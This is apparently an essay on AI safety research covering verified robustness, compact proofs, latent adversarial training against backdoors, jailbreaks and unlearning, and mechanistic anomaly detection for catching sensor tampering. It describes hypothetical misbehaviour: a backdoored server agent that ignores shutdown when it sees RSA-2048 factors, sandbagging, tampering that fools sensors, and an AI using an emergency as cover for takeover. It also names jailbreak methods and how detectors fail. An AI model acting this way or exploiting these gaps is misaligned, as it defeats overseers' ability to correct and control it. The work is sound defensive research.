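On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their two-billion-parameter model classified 57.0% of images correctly. For 41.2% of images, its answer was correct and provably stayed the same under every change within a radius of 36/255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that radius allows one color value in one pixel to change by 36 of its 255 steps, or many values to each change by much less. A second model, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% correctly and had certificates for 22.4%.

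These are proofs for networks of substantial size, and the bound for each photograph covers every hidden state that the permitted changes to it can produce. But each proof covers only a tiny region around one photograph. Unfamiliar photographs generally lie outside all of these regions, and they are the untested inputs that developers most want to know about.

Verification also requires a formal specification of what to prove. "The label must not change" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for resisting shutdown. Christiano thought the complexity of verifying large networks might be manageable if developers trained a network to be verifiable and certified only an easy property that it satisfied by a wide margin. At first sight, the lack of a specification seemed to him more like an unfixable problem. One of his suggestions was to use a trusted model of an overseer as the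 specification. This model could be slow, since it would not be needed once the network was in use.

Shah objected that a verifier would have to consult the specification far more often than training does, and that the gap would widen in more complex environments. Christiano was not sure this held in general, because verification might not add much computation if the property is easy to satisfy and the task uses nearly all of the network's capacity. The competition doesn't test either view, because all of its properties were given as formulas that a computer can check quickly.

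### Proofs built from an explanation

Standard verifiers work mainly from a network's weights and architecture and don't use an explanation of what the network has learned to do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by first working out the algorithm a network had learned. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences are few enough to check every one.

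Each model attends more to larger numbers, with the attention weight growing by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers has little effect.

The team turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths. One proof uses the fact that if a model is right on certain simpler sequences, it must be right on the original. The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other from the original. There are far fewer of them, so the proof is much shorter. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out.

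| Proof | Computing operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, but bound related terms separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ for the same reason that the two-unit network caused a false alarm. When two terms depend on the same number, finding the worst case for each separately lets that number take two values at once. The team reduced this problem by moving the shared part of one term into the other before taking the worst case, which doubled the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

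Even so, small errors compounded in the proof. The matrix that controls attention acts more than 600 times as strongly in one direction as in any other, so ignoring the other directions changes little. But it is a product of four matrices. When the team approximated each of the four and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless. The team had no short explanation of why the errors don't build up in practice, and suspects that for many networks no such explanation exists. That would be a serious obstacle to proofs about deep networks, where errors have many more layers in which to combine.

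Unlike the certificates for photographs, these proofs cover all inputs, but they bound only the average accuracy. A bound of 95.3% allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences. To rule out every wrong answer, the bound would have to exceed 1 − 1/16,777,216. The method would work with a score for acceptable behavior instead of accuracy, but only if someone could write that score as a formula.

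*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Based on the results so far, grading explanations seems a more realistic use of compact proofs than certifying a large model. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates based on typical behavior.

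### Training against disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training attacks the model's hidden states without proving anything about its behavior. Adam Jermyn proposed it as a form of relaxed adversarial training in *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022). In his version, an adversary called the Surgeon changes some of the agent's activations to make it do badly, and the agent learns to behave well despite them. He compares the changes to intrusive thoughts, which a safe agent should be able to have without acting on them.

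The Surgeon needs limits. If the goal is to stop a language model from writing a certain word, a Surgeon that can freely alter the last layer will always make the model write it, and the model can learn nothing from the training. Jermyn suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

A commenter pointed out that the cap could protect the RSA trigger. Suppose the activation that records the factors is very large when they are present and close to zero otherwise. A Surgeon limited to small changes can't switch this activation on directly. It would have to find a combination of small changes in earlier layers that does so, which might be as hard as factoring RSA-2048. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small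 ones. That helps if a single activation triggers the behavior, but the developers still have to choose the limit without knowing how large a change that activation needs.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the idea on image and language models. They split a network into two parts. The early layers *f* turn an input *xᵢ* into a hidden state, and the later layers *g* turn that state into an output. If *yᵢ* is the desired output, *L* the loss and *δᵢ* the disturbance, training looks for parameters *θ* that achieve

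min over *θ* of Σᵢ max over *δᵢ* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*xᵢ*) + *δᵢ*), *yᵢ*), with the size of *δᵢ* at most *ε*

For each training example, the adversary finds a disturbance of limited size that makes the loss as large as it can. Training then changes the network to reduce that loss, and the two steps repeat. This version is untargeted, meaning the adversary pushes the model away from the right answer without aiming for a particular wrong one.

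Latent adversarial training meets neither condition for a sound bound. The adversary searches a small region around the hidden state of each training example, and an unfamiliar input may produce a state outside all of these regions, as an input of 1 did in the two-unit network. The search also covers many states that no input can produce, but this doesn't make up for the real states it leaves out. Because the adversary searches by following gradients, it can also miss the worst disturbance within a region.

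Casper and colleagues hope that a model trained to withstand disturbances to its activations will also withstand failures its developers never thought of. They don't expect anyone to tamper with activations in deployment. To test this hope, they planted backdoors in each model with poisoned training data, then fine-tuned it on clean data using latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training, or random disturbances to the hidden state. For text, ordinary adversarial training meant disturbing the numerical representations of the words, not writing new sentences. Fine-tuning did not include the triggers under any of the three methods.

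The image model was a ResNet-50 with eight backdoors. The team tested it on the triggers and on 18 kinds of attack that it had not trained on, and varied *ε* to see how much accuracy on normal images each method lost in exchange for robustness. They then measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. Latent adversarial training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for the unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by an added patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the picture.

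The gains on text were much smaller. One experiment trained a DeBERTa-v3-large classifier on Redwood's injury data and tested it on the human-written adversarial passages from the original project. Latent adversarial training outperformed ordinary adversarial training by 1.1% on these passages and 1.0% on the backdoors, again measured by the area under the curve.

The last experiment, with the chat model Llama-2-7B, gives the most reason for caution. The team planted the same eight backdoors in two versions that used different fine-tuning data. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better with one dataset, while ordinary adversarial training worked better with the other. Under some settings, every method, including random disturbances, made a backdoor stronger.

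The team could see this because they knew the triggers. A developer who didn't know them couldn't tell from clean data whether the training had weakened or strengthened a backdoor. Choosing the settings raises a similar problem. Casper and colleagues picked the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across several, and found the method sensitive to that choice. They also had no principled way to choose *ε*. Nobody can measure a model's robustness to a failure they haven't thought of, so a developer would have to tune the method on known failures and hope the settings also work for unknown ones.

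### Aiming at a known kind of failure

An adversary can search more efficiently if the developers know what the bad behavior looks like, even if they don't know what triggers it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the adversary a target. For each prompt they supplied a harmful answer *ỹᵢ* as well as a harmless one. The adversary looks for the disturbance that makes the harmful answer most likely,

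min over *δᵢ* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*xᵢ*) + *δᵢ*), *ỹᵢ*)

and training then makes the model prefer the harmless answer under that disturbance. In most of the experiments the adversary worked on four layers spread through the network. It changed activations only at the positions of the prompt, so it couldn't simply write the answer itself.

The team first used this against jailbreaks. They compared ordinary refusal training for Llama-3-8B with a version that added latent adversarial training and adversarial changes to the word representations. The table shows how often each attack got a harmful answer. The results for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs.

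| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automatic search for a trigger text (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient search for a string of tokens (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

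None of these attacks appeared in training, so the model became more robust to unfamiliar ways of asking. The improvement can't all be attributed to the hidden layers, though, because the last column adds two methods at once. The model's score on a broad knowledge test also fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama-2-7B, the combined method did at least as well on all but one measure as a method that trains on real adversarial text, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

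The zeros mean that these particular attacks found nothing. The team still got past the Llama-3 model's defenses by hand, claiming to be studying twentieth-century history and asking about the history of Molotov cocktails and how people make them. This request was far simpler than most of the automatic attacks.

The backdoor experiment is closer to the server agent's case. Other researchers had trained five language models to answer harmfully whenever a secret keyword appeared. The team fine-tuned these models to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent adversarial training. Neither version used the keywords. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the keyword "SpyL4bb" present, the average score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 2.78 after fine-tuning with latent adversarial training.

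Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest that the method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they meet a hidden trigger. That seems too strong even for their own five models. After latent adversarial training, the keyword "ILoveAppleJuice" still made answers much worse, with an average score of 0.00 against 3.95 without it. The team also knew roughly what the hidden behavior was and trained against examples of harmful text. The results show that developers can weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger, which matters a good deal for the RSA example, but they don't show what would happen if the developers guessed the wrong behavior.

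The team's third use was unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. The team trained Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books, and adding latent adversarial training made that knowledge harder to recover by asking in Spanish, using a jailbreak or supplying a summary of the books. With a summary in the prompt, the model's familiarity score was 0.575 before unlearning, 0.116 after unlearning without latent adversarial training, and 0.039 with it.

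A harder test used knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zephyr-7B answered 62.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. One unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, or to 26.9% when combined with latent adversarial training. The team then trained each version on the same two examples of the forbidden text, up to 20 times. Scores rose to 63.0% without latent adversarial training and 55.4% with it. Averaged over all the methods and both subjects in this test (the other was cybersecurity), retraining restored about 75% of the lost accuracy in models without latent adversarial training and about 60% in models with it.

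A model that had lost the knowledge would be very unlikely to regain it from two examples, so most of it must still have been there, easy to restore even though the questions didn't elicit it. Sheshadri and colleagues had hoped that attacking hidden states would remove the circuitry behind unwanted behavior, and they say their results support this hypothesis without confirming it. The relearning results are evidence against the stronger version of the hypothesis. They also show how a model could pass every behavioral test of unlearning with a score of 26.9%, barely better than guessing, and still keep most of the capability.

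### Successors in 2026

All of these language models had fewer than ten billion parameters. Later work has mostly tried to make the method more efficient or broader. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) argues that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. It trains on abstract personality traits instead of specific harmful behaviors, and claims similar robustness with a thousandth of the examples. If that holds up, it would help with failures nobody has listed, because developers wouldn't need an example of each one, though the result would still cover only the attacks tested.

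*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for both the defense and the attack. The defense trains a small set of edits to the model's hidden states instead of retraining all of its weights, and works best when the edits avoid the very late layers. The adversary attacks a smaller copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons in part of the network. This makes the search less exhaustive, since a rare trigger could depend on neurons that seem unimportant on ordinary inputs. The paper tests classifiers built on language models and leaves open-ended text for later work.

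*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the most direct criticism, arguing that the attacks used in latent adversarial training produce too narrow a range of bad behavior. A model may learn to resist the few harmful answers its developers chose as targets but remain vulnerable to producing others. The paper proposes searching without targets for disturbances that produce many different harmful responses, and reports better robustness with no loss of usefulness. However, this search still starts from plain harmful requests, so it may never include the ordinary stop command on which the server agent with the RSA trigger fails.

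## Flagging outputs that arise for unusual reasons: the case for mechanistic anomaly detection

Every method so far requires finding a dangerous case before the model encounters it. With mechanistic anomaly detection, a detector instead checks each output when the server agent produces it, comparing how the agent produced that output with how it produced similar outputs on trusted data.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano leads. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) predicts that recognizing a backdoor trigger when it arrives will be "radically easier" than finding it by studying the model beforehand. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting a model's knowledge when people can't check the answers themselves.

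### The diamond and the cameras

In ARC's main example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner can use the model to predict the footage under each security plan and pick a plan that keeps the diamond in view. But under some plans the footage would show a diamond even if the real one were gone, because a robber might swap it for a fake between two frames of video or tamper with the cameras. The predicted footage would look the same as if the real diamond were safe, so the owner couldn't tell the difference by looking at it. The model may well represent the difference internally, since it has to predict that the fake will look right.

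Footage of a diamond is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to fit together, several cameras have to show consistent views, and the object has to stay the same from one moment to the next. In the trusted set, where the owner is confident that nobody tampered with anything, all of this happens because the cameras pick up light from an unchanging arrangement of atoms. ARC calls this the normal reason.

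After a swap, the picture stays steady because the robber built something that reflects light in the same way, which isn't the normal reason. ARC argues that even a replica with every atom in the right position wouldn't restore the normal reason. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but here a very large disturbance happened to leave their arrangement unchanged. If a robber kept the diamond on camera for entirely the normal reason, ARC would be willing to say that he hadn't stolen it.

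The detector needs an explanation of the model's predictions, not of what happens in the vault. ARC wants to know how these particular weights, run on these inputs, produce this pattern of predictions. Saying that the model predicts a diamond because training made it match reality is too general, since that is equally true when the model correctly predicts footage of a fake. ARC doesn't expect a proof for any complex model and would settle for a heuristic explanation, which supports numerical estimates without being a proof, but even that is hard to find.

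### What the usual mechanisms account for

ARC then states the problem for any model. Let *f* be a function that takes an input and returns a number. It combines the model with some property of the output, so *f* might be 1 if the predicted footage shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. Let *D* be the trusted set, E[*f*] the average of *f* over *D*, and *x*\* a new input. The detector has to determine how much of the deviation

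*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms that make *f* vary on *D*, and how much comes from something new. If something new accounts for much of it, the output is a mechanistic anomaly.

For example, suppose the diamond is in the vault in half of the trusted cases, so that E[*f*] is 0.5. On a new input the model predicts a diamond, so the deviation is +0.5. If the diamond is there, the usual mechanism accounts for the whole deviation. If a robber has taken the diamond and faked the picture, the usual mechanism alone would have given 0, a deviation of −0.5. Tampering must then have contributed +1 to raise the deviation from −0.5 to +0.5.

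This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs or outputs. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, illustrated the ordinary kind to Filan in 2023 with a factory that measures its widgets and refuses to sell any that are several standard deviations from the average, without needing to know what is wrong with them. A mechanistic detector would apply the same idea to a model's reasoning. If a model has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen, the input is unusual, but the detector should not flag it as long as the model uses the same method of addition. Conversely, two long numbers in a log file full of long numbers look ordinary, but if they are the factors of RSA-2048, they change what the server agent does.

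Xu would also apply the detector to the model's prediction of what a plan will lead to, so the owner could reject a flagged plan before it causes any harm.

### Testing every explanation that might be the right one

A real network may predict a diamond for a thousand different reasons. The trusted set may also contain a few cases of tampering that the owner missed, in which case a full explanation of the model's behavior on *D* would include tampering as one of its mechanisms. The owner can't just delete the bad mechanisms, because nobody has labeled them. ARC proposes a test that works without labels:

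1. Find an explanation of the behavior on *D* that consists of separable mechanisms.
2. Choose a number ε larger than the total probability of bad reasons in *D*.
3. Keep every sub-explanation, meaning every selection of those mechanisms, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on *D*.
4. Flag *x*\* if any of the sub-explanations kept in step 3 fails to account for the behavior on *x*\*.

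One possible selection contains all the good mechanisms and none of the bad ones. Step 3 always keeps this selection because it leaves out less than ε of the behavior. The owner doesn't know which selection it is, but a single failure is enough to trigger a flag. Tampering will therefore be flagged, provided that the explanation separates it from everything else and the owner hasn't set ε too low.

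Two vaults with made-up figures illustrate the test. In both, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a defense stopped a robber, or because somebody tampered with the sensors. In the first vault, these reasons account for 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 of the trusted cases. In the second, robbers are much rarer, and the shares are 0.9985, 0.0005 and 0.001. The owner sets ε at 0.002, so a selection of reasons must account for at least 0.998 of the trusted cases.

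| Mechanisms in the selection | First vault | Second vault |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, defense, tampering | 1 | 1 |
| No theft, defense | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| No theft, tampering | 0.901 | 0.9995 |
| No theft | 0.9 | 0.9985 |

Selections that leave out "no theft" fall far short in both vaults. In the first vault, only the top two rows reach 0.998. The second row doesn't account for tampering, so the test flags any new case of it. Both rows account for defense, so a successful defense passes the test.

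The test would catch the server agent's trigger in a similar way. A sub-explanation can treat "no match with RSA-2048" as a constant without losing accuracy on trusted data. When an input contains the factors, that sub-explanation wrongly implies the agent will halt, and the test flags the output.

The test works only if it limits which sub-explanations can be chosen. If a sub-explanation could pick out individual cases, "every mechanism, except in cases exactly like this one" would lose almost nothing on *D* but always fail on *x*\*, so the test would flag every input. ARC says that choosing a sub-explanation must resemble choosing terms from a sum, but it has no general rule that ensures this.

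Ramana Kumar, commenting on ARC's post, doubted that an explanation of a network's circuits would track what people care about. The network's version of "objects stay where they are" might match the human one on every trusted case but diverge during some strange theft, and the usual explanation would then cover the theft as well. Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2022) replied that such an explanation does no harm as long as another one covers the trusted cases but not the theft, because the test flags the theft if any explanation of the trusted cases fails to cover it. He asked for a concrete example with no such alternative explanation and said he couldn't find one. Kumar then complained that the claim was unfalsifiable, since a counterexample would need a model that represents the diamond as gone while the usual explanation still applies, and those requirements seem contradictory. It is hard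 to see how either could win the argument without an agreed definition of "explanation", and Christiano more or less conceded that it would have to wait for such a definition.

Another commenter worried that if a second AI has to check the first one's reasons, a third may have to check the second, and so on. Christiano answered that the detector doesn't need a second AI's judgment. Finding an explanation and finding a sub-explanation that fails are both search problems, and an ordinary program can verify a candidate answer to either. If he is right, ARC's test has an advantage over Hubinger's overseer, which has to trust at least some of what the agent tells it.

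### False alarms on harmless novelty

In the second vault, all four selections reach 0.998. The third row leaves out defense, so the test flags a successful defense along with tampering. Choosing a different ε doesn't help, because ε has to be larger than 0.001 to allow for the tampering, and any such value also lets the test drop defense, which accounts for only 0.0005. When the mechanisms are separate like this, a harmless one avoids being flagged only if its share is larger than ε, so it must be more common than all the bad ones combined.

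ARC considers some of these false alarms manageable. For example, if the diamond stays in view for a billion equally common reasons and ε is one in a billion, the test flags even ordinary cases because it can't distinguish any single reason from tampering. The owner could collect cleaner data and lower ε, or ask the AI for plans that work for the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions.

Cleaner data doesn't stop the test from flagging a defense that never occurred in the trusted set. If nobody attempted a robbery while the owner was collecting data, the test flags the first successful defense as well as the first tampering, because both are new. This is the main objection to mechanistic anomaly detection, because people want capable AI systems largely to handle situations nobody has handled before. Xu's standard example is a meteor heading for Earth, which the AI would have to deflect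 by a method not seen in training. A commenter on ARC's post gave the example of a cure for cancer. No successful cures exist to compare it with, so a new one can't work "for the normal reason".

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, extends the diamond example to a case involving nanobots, which appeared in none of the trusted cases. A robber sends a swarm of them to steal the diamond, but the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of the diamond staying "for the usual reason" would include this case and still exclude tampering.

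Matolcsi also expects false alarms from much smaller changes, such as a robber bringing a slightly different drilling machine. His colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause them. He admits that the disagreement may not mean much yet, since nobody has an algorithm to test. But Xu's rule of thumb suggests that small changes can matter. Xu would probably flag anything that was constant in training and has now changed, which catches the RSA trigger. He points out that if every training example dates from before 2023, the same rule raises an alarm when the model first sees the year 2024.

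### Living with the flags

ARC's first reply is that false alarms may be acceptable if somebody has time to investigate them. In the favorable case, which Xu calls "in-distribution", new inputs come from the same source as the trusted set, and none requires an urgent and inventive response. The developers whitelist every mechanism from the trusted set and flag outputs that involve any other mechanism. When a flagged output turns out to be harmless, they add its mechanism to the whitelist.

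This would already improve on testing. An agent that misbehaves at random once in a billion uses will almost certainly pass a million tests. A detector only has to flag the misbehavior when it happens, even if it never appeared in testing.

Xu estimates that with a million trusted cases, the false alarm rate would be around one in a million, because anything more common would already be on the whitelist. This is right for a single rare mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together produce a higher rate. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless mechanisms, each arising once in a million cases. After a million trusted cases, each still has about a 37% chance of never having appeared, so roughly 370 are missing from the whitelist. About one new case in 2,700 will then raise a false alarm. At a million uses a day, that means 370 investigations on the first day, though the number falls as the whitelist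 grows.

The developers could also restrict the AI to plans that work by familiar mechanisms. ARC thinks such an AI could still be superhuman, and might carry out plans nobody understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. How much this would limit the AI depends on how its reasoning is organized. A strict version would rule out the meteor plan and the cancer cure. ARC accepts that its original goal, eliciting what a model knows in unfamiliar situations, requires more than flagging every unfamiliar situation.

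### Looking for a common cause

Xu's more ambitious reply is that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but may be in the vault "for any reason". Christiano gave the same answer to the commenter with the cancer example. The patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is being healthy, but the cure can be entirely new. The detector should ignore how a plan keeps the diamond in the vault and examine only how the diamond produces the camera image.

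A single sensor isn't enough to identify where the causal path to its reading begins. ARC therefore adds a pressure plate under the diamond and looks for the earliest point where the causal histories of the two readings meet. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, or when a defense succeeds, these histories meet at the diamond being safe. When a robber fakes the readings, he affects each sensor by a path that doesn't go through the diamond.

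Xu illustrates the correlation that needs explaining with a diamond that is present half the time, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on in 25% of cases, but both are on in 50% because the diamond switches them on together.

The revised test considers only sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the cases in *D* in which both sensors are on, and that account for each sensor's reading separately on the new input. It flags the input if at least one of these sub-explanations doesn't account for the two sensors being on *together*.

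Such a sub-explanation exists when a robber tampers with both sensors. It includes "tampering turns on the camera reading" and "tampering turns on the plate reading" but leaves out the tendency of the two to coincide. They almost never coincided in *D*, so leaving this out weakens the explanation there by less than ε. But the sub-explanation does not account for the joint reading on the new input, so the test flags the plan.

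No such sub-explanation exists when the defense succeeds. Any sub-explanation that accounts for either sensor's reading on the new input must include the fact that the defense kept the diamond safe. It must also include the fact that a safe diamond turns both sensors on together, because this accounts for nearly all the joint readings in *D*. The joint reading on the new input follows from these two facts, so the plan passes even though the defense is new.

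In ARC's statistical explanations, the tendency of two quantities to vary together (their covariance) is a separate term, and leaving it out makes the estimate worse but not contradictory. It is therefore possible to accept that each sensor is on while denying that both are, although Xu acknowledged, when Filan queried it, that this sounds absurd.

Xu gives a toy version with five levers, each of which costs $1 to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on one sensor and the fifth turns on the other. A search for cheap plans will first find the cheapest way to get both sensors on, which is to pull the last two levers for $2. The original test would flag both this plan and the $3 wall, since neither appeared in training. The revised test should flag only the $2 plan.

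Filan pointed out that the two false readings may have a common cause: the AI wants the diamond to look safe. If the AI is good at getting what it wants, that predicts both readings. Xu replied that an explanation must also cover how the particular action works, and the action has to manipulate each sensor separately. He was less sure what would happen if the AI had been trying to make the diamond look safe throughout the trusted set. That uncertainty matters a good deal for a scheming model, because its betrayal might not register as unusual.

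Harmless improvements to the sensors could also cause trouble. If people watch the camera feeds, an AI that keeps those people healthy or makes the electronics more reliable also changes how the readings relate to each other. Xu proposes that people control the upgrades and make them gradually. An owner with five trusted cameras could add a sixth, use the first five to confirm that the diamond is safe, and collect a new trusted set of readings from all six. This seems workable for cameras, though it would rule out some of the help people might want from an AI.

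ARC had mostly set the common-cause proposal aside by the time it published it, because the details depend on what an explanation is.

### Taking a plan apart

Matolcsi describes a related proposal that ARC came to rely on to distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. Half-finished tampering tends to leave sensors with conflicting readings, so the detector would have the model predict the footage for different parts of a plan and flag the plan if any part produces conflicting footage. Suppose a dishonest plan fakes two cameras. Without the step that fakes the second, one camera will show a diamond and the other an empty vault. An honest plan might instead consist of locking the vault and posting a guard. Removing the lock may let the robber in, but then every camera will show an empty vault.

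Matolcsi thinks this is clever and might sometimes be useful, but he objects that nobody knows how to do it for an AI whose plans aren't in a readable language. He also can't see why heuristic explanations would be especially good for it. Researchers could delete pieces of the plan more or less at random, or add noise to the AI's activations, and watch for inconsistent predictions. He considers such experiments promising, but they don't need the rest of ARC's program. Testing every subset of a plan's steps also takes exponential time, since a 20-step plan has about a million subsets and a 40-step plan has about a trillion. He worries less about this because an efficient search could probably avoid trying them all.

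All the tampering may also depend on a single step. If the AI hires people to fake the cameras, or builds another AI to do it, removing that step prevents all the tampering, and the cameras agree. ARC's answer would be to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. An explanation of why the cameras show a diamond would mention that the hired people fake the first camera and that they fake the second, and the detector could drop one of these facts. Matolcsi says he never understood how this would work for honest plans. For example, a good defense succeeds partly because gravity is constant. He has no idea whether dropping that fact from the explanation would make the predicted footage inconsistent, and it isn't clear that anyone else knows.

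In Matolcsi's last case, a robber plans to steal the diamond and fake both cameras, and the AI responds with an honest plan to lock the vault and protect each camera. If we remove the lock and the second camera's protection, the robber gets the diamond, the first camera shows an empty vault, and the second shows his fake picture. Because the cameras disagree, the detector flags the AI's honest plan. Matolcsi reports that ARC accepts this as a weakness and has no solution. The weakness is serious because a capable robber has a strong reason to tamper with the cameras, and the detector would then flag an honest AI whenever it did its job properly.

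### Fixing what counts as an anomaly

Part of the difficulty is defining an anomaly, and ARC often works on a simpler problem that avoids this. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls this problem safe distillation and describes it as a variant of mechanistic anomaly detection for cases with a formal specification of what the developers want to know. In Matolcsi's version, the developers have a slow model *T* that they trust and a fast, untrusted model *U* trained to do the same tasks. An anomaly is any case in which *U* does something that *T* wouldn't. The detector has to catch these cases in about the time *U* takes to run, so it can't run *T* to check.

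Safe distillation clearly defines what the detector should flag. The harmless defense is no longer a puzzle, because it counts as normal if *T* would have chosen it. But Matolcsi doubts that having *T* makes detection any easier. Suppose *T* is an exhaustive search through possible chess games, which is reliable but impossibly slow, and *U* is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, and the detector would have to identify why in order to notice when *U* deliberately plays badly. Matolcsi can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in an exhaustive search. He expects the same trouble when *T* reasons at length in words or looks things up on the internet while *U* answers at once.

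Since then, ARC has put most of its effort elsewhere. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the program, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". It reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many of the researcher's colleagues are still optimistic. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) still believes that explanations would let developers define what they want by the causes of the patterns they observe. He says ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. Xu had already told Filan in 2023 that the most likely outcome was that none of it would work.

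### Detecting anomalies without heuristic arguments

Developers could still build useful detectors without a theory of explanation. Erik Jenner and two collaborators, Rehnberg and Daniels, define the problem in a form that researchers can experiment on now. Their setup has a function *f*, usually a neural network, trusted inputs on which they assume *f* behaves normally, and untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous. The detector can learn from *f* and the trusted inputs. It may also see untrusted inputs, but without labels, which would turn the task into ordinary supervised learning. The three researchers acknowledge that no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism exists and that finding one may be the largest part of the problem. For now, they would rely on examples in which the right answer seems clear.

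Jenner reaches the idea from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do. A simple network might first estimate which of three things has happened in the vault: the diamond is safe, it is gone, or it is gone and somebody has put up a screen with a picture of it. The network then predicts what the camera will show. Researchers who study it only on inputs without tampering can learn how the first two possibilities affect the prediction. They will also notice another part of the network that never seems to matter.

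When a robber does put up a screen, the neglected part determines the prediction. The output no longer follows from the parts the researchers understand, so they can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about screens. Jenner points out that they didn't need to understand the other parts either. The detector only needs a map of which parts of the network normally determine which others, and it can flag any input on which the map fails. A program might be able to produce this map without anyone interpreting it.

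Some detectors don't even use the map. One simple method records the network's activations on trusted inputs, fits a multidimensional bell curve to them, and flags any new input whose activations are very improbable under that curve. Jenner finds such methods rather unprincipled, because they ignore how the network computes its answer, but expects them to be strong baselines. They may also flag inputs that are merely unusual, since a very large sum can produce unusual activations even when the network adds in the usual way. In experiments, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found detectors that separated normal from anomalous cases well, but only on some tasks.

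Jenner and his collaborators also suggest a version of ARC's test in which the detector searches a limited space for any explanation that fits the trusted data but fails on the new input. However, detectors that don't use heuristic arguments can still raise false alarms. If people can verify a case with enough effort, Jenner thinks the trusted set might eventually cover so much that flagging everything else is acceptable. If they can't, the detector has to generalize correctly from easy trusted cases to harder ones, which he says requires something more.

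### What to do when the alarm goes off

Flags are most useful for deciding which cases to check closely when people can't check them all. Jenner imagines a small company staffed entirely by AI systems, whose owner wants it to make money legally. A human auditor checks the company regularly, and a model predicts the auditor's conclusions. The trusted set consists of a few periods in which somebody watched the company closely enough to be sure that nobody was trying to fool the auditor. If the model later predicts a clean audit for a different reason than it did in those periods, perhaps because the auditor won't spot a forged document, the detector flags the prediction and the owner pays for a much more thorough audit than the company could usually afford.

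Sometimes even a thorough audit won't reveal what happened. Jenner suggests that the company's owner might then have to assume the worst and, for example, train the AI systems to avoid whatever they were doing. This makes false alarms worse, since the company would also give up harmless ways of working that nobody could verify. If the detector flags a training example, developers can investigate or discard it before the model learns from it.

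For a model already in use, ARC's default is to shut it down and retrain it on the flagged case. The server agent could return to service once it halts properly on inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048. ARC names two situations in which this isn't enough. In the first, people may be unable to judge what the model should have done, even after the detector flags the case, so they have nothing reliable to train on. In the second, even a short shutdown may cause a catastrophe.

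Xu's meteor fits the second situation. The detector flags the AI's plan because it is unfamiliar. If people stop the plan to investigate, the meteor may arrive before they finish. If they let it continue, they are relying on an AI that may be using the emergency as cover for a takeover, which the detector was meant to catch. A robber could exploit the same weakness in the vault. If he knew that any new kind of defense would trigger a shutdown of the system guarding the diamond, he could attack in a way that required a new defense. ARC says that cases like these need some other mechanism but doesn't specify one. At the least, the owner would need a second, simpler system to protect the diamond while the first was offline.

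## Explaining a network well enough to estimate rare failures

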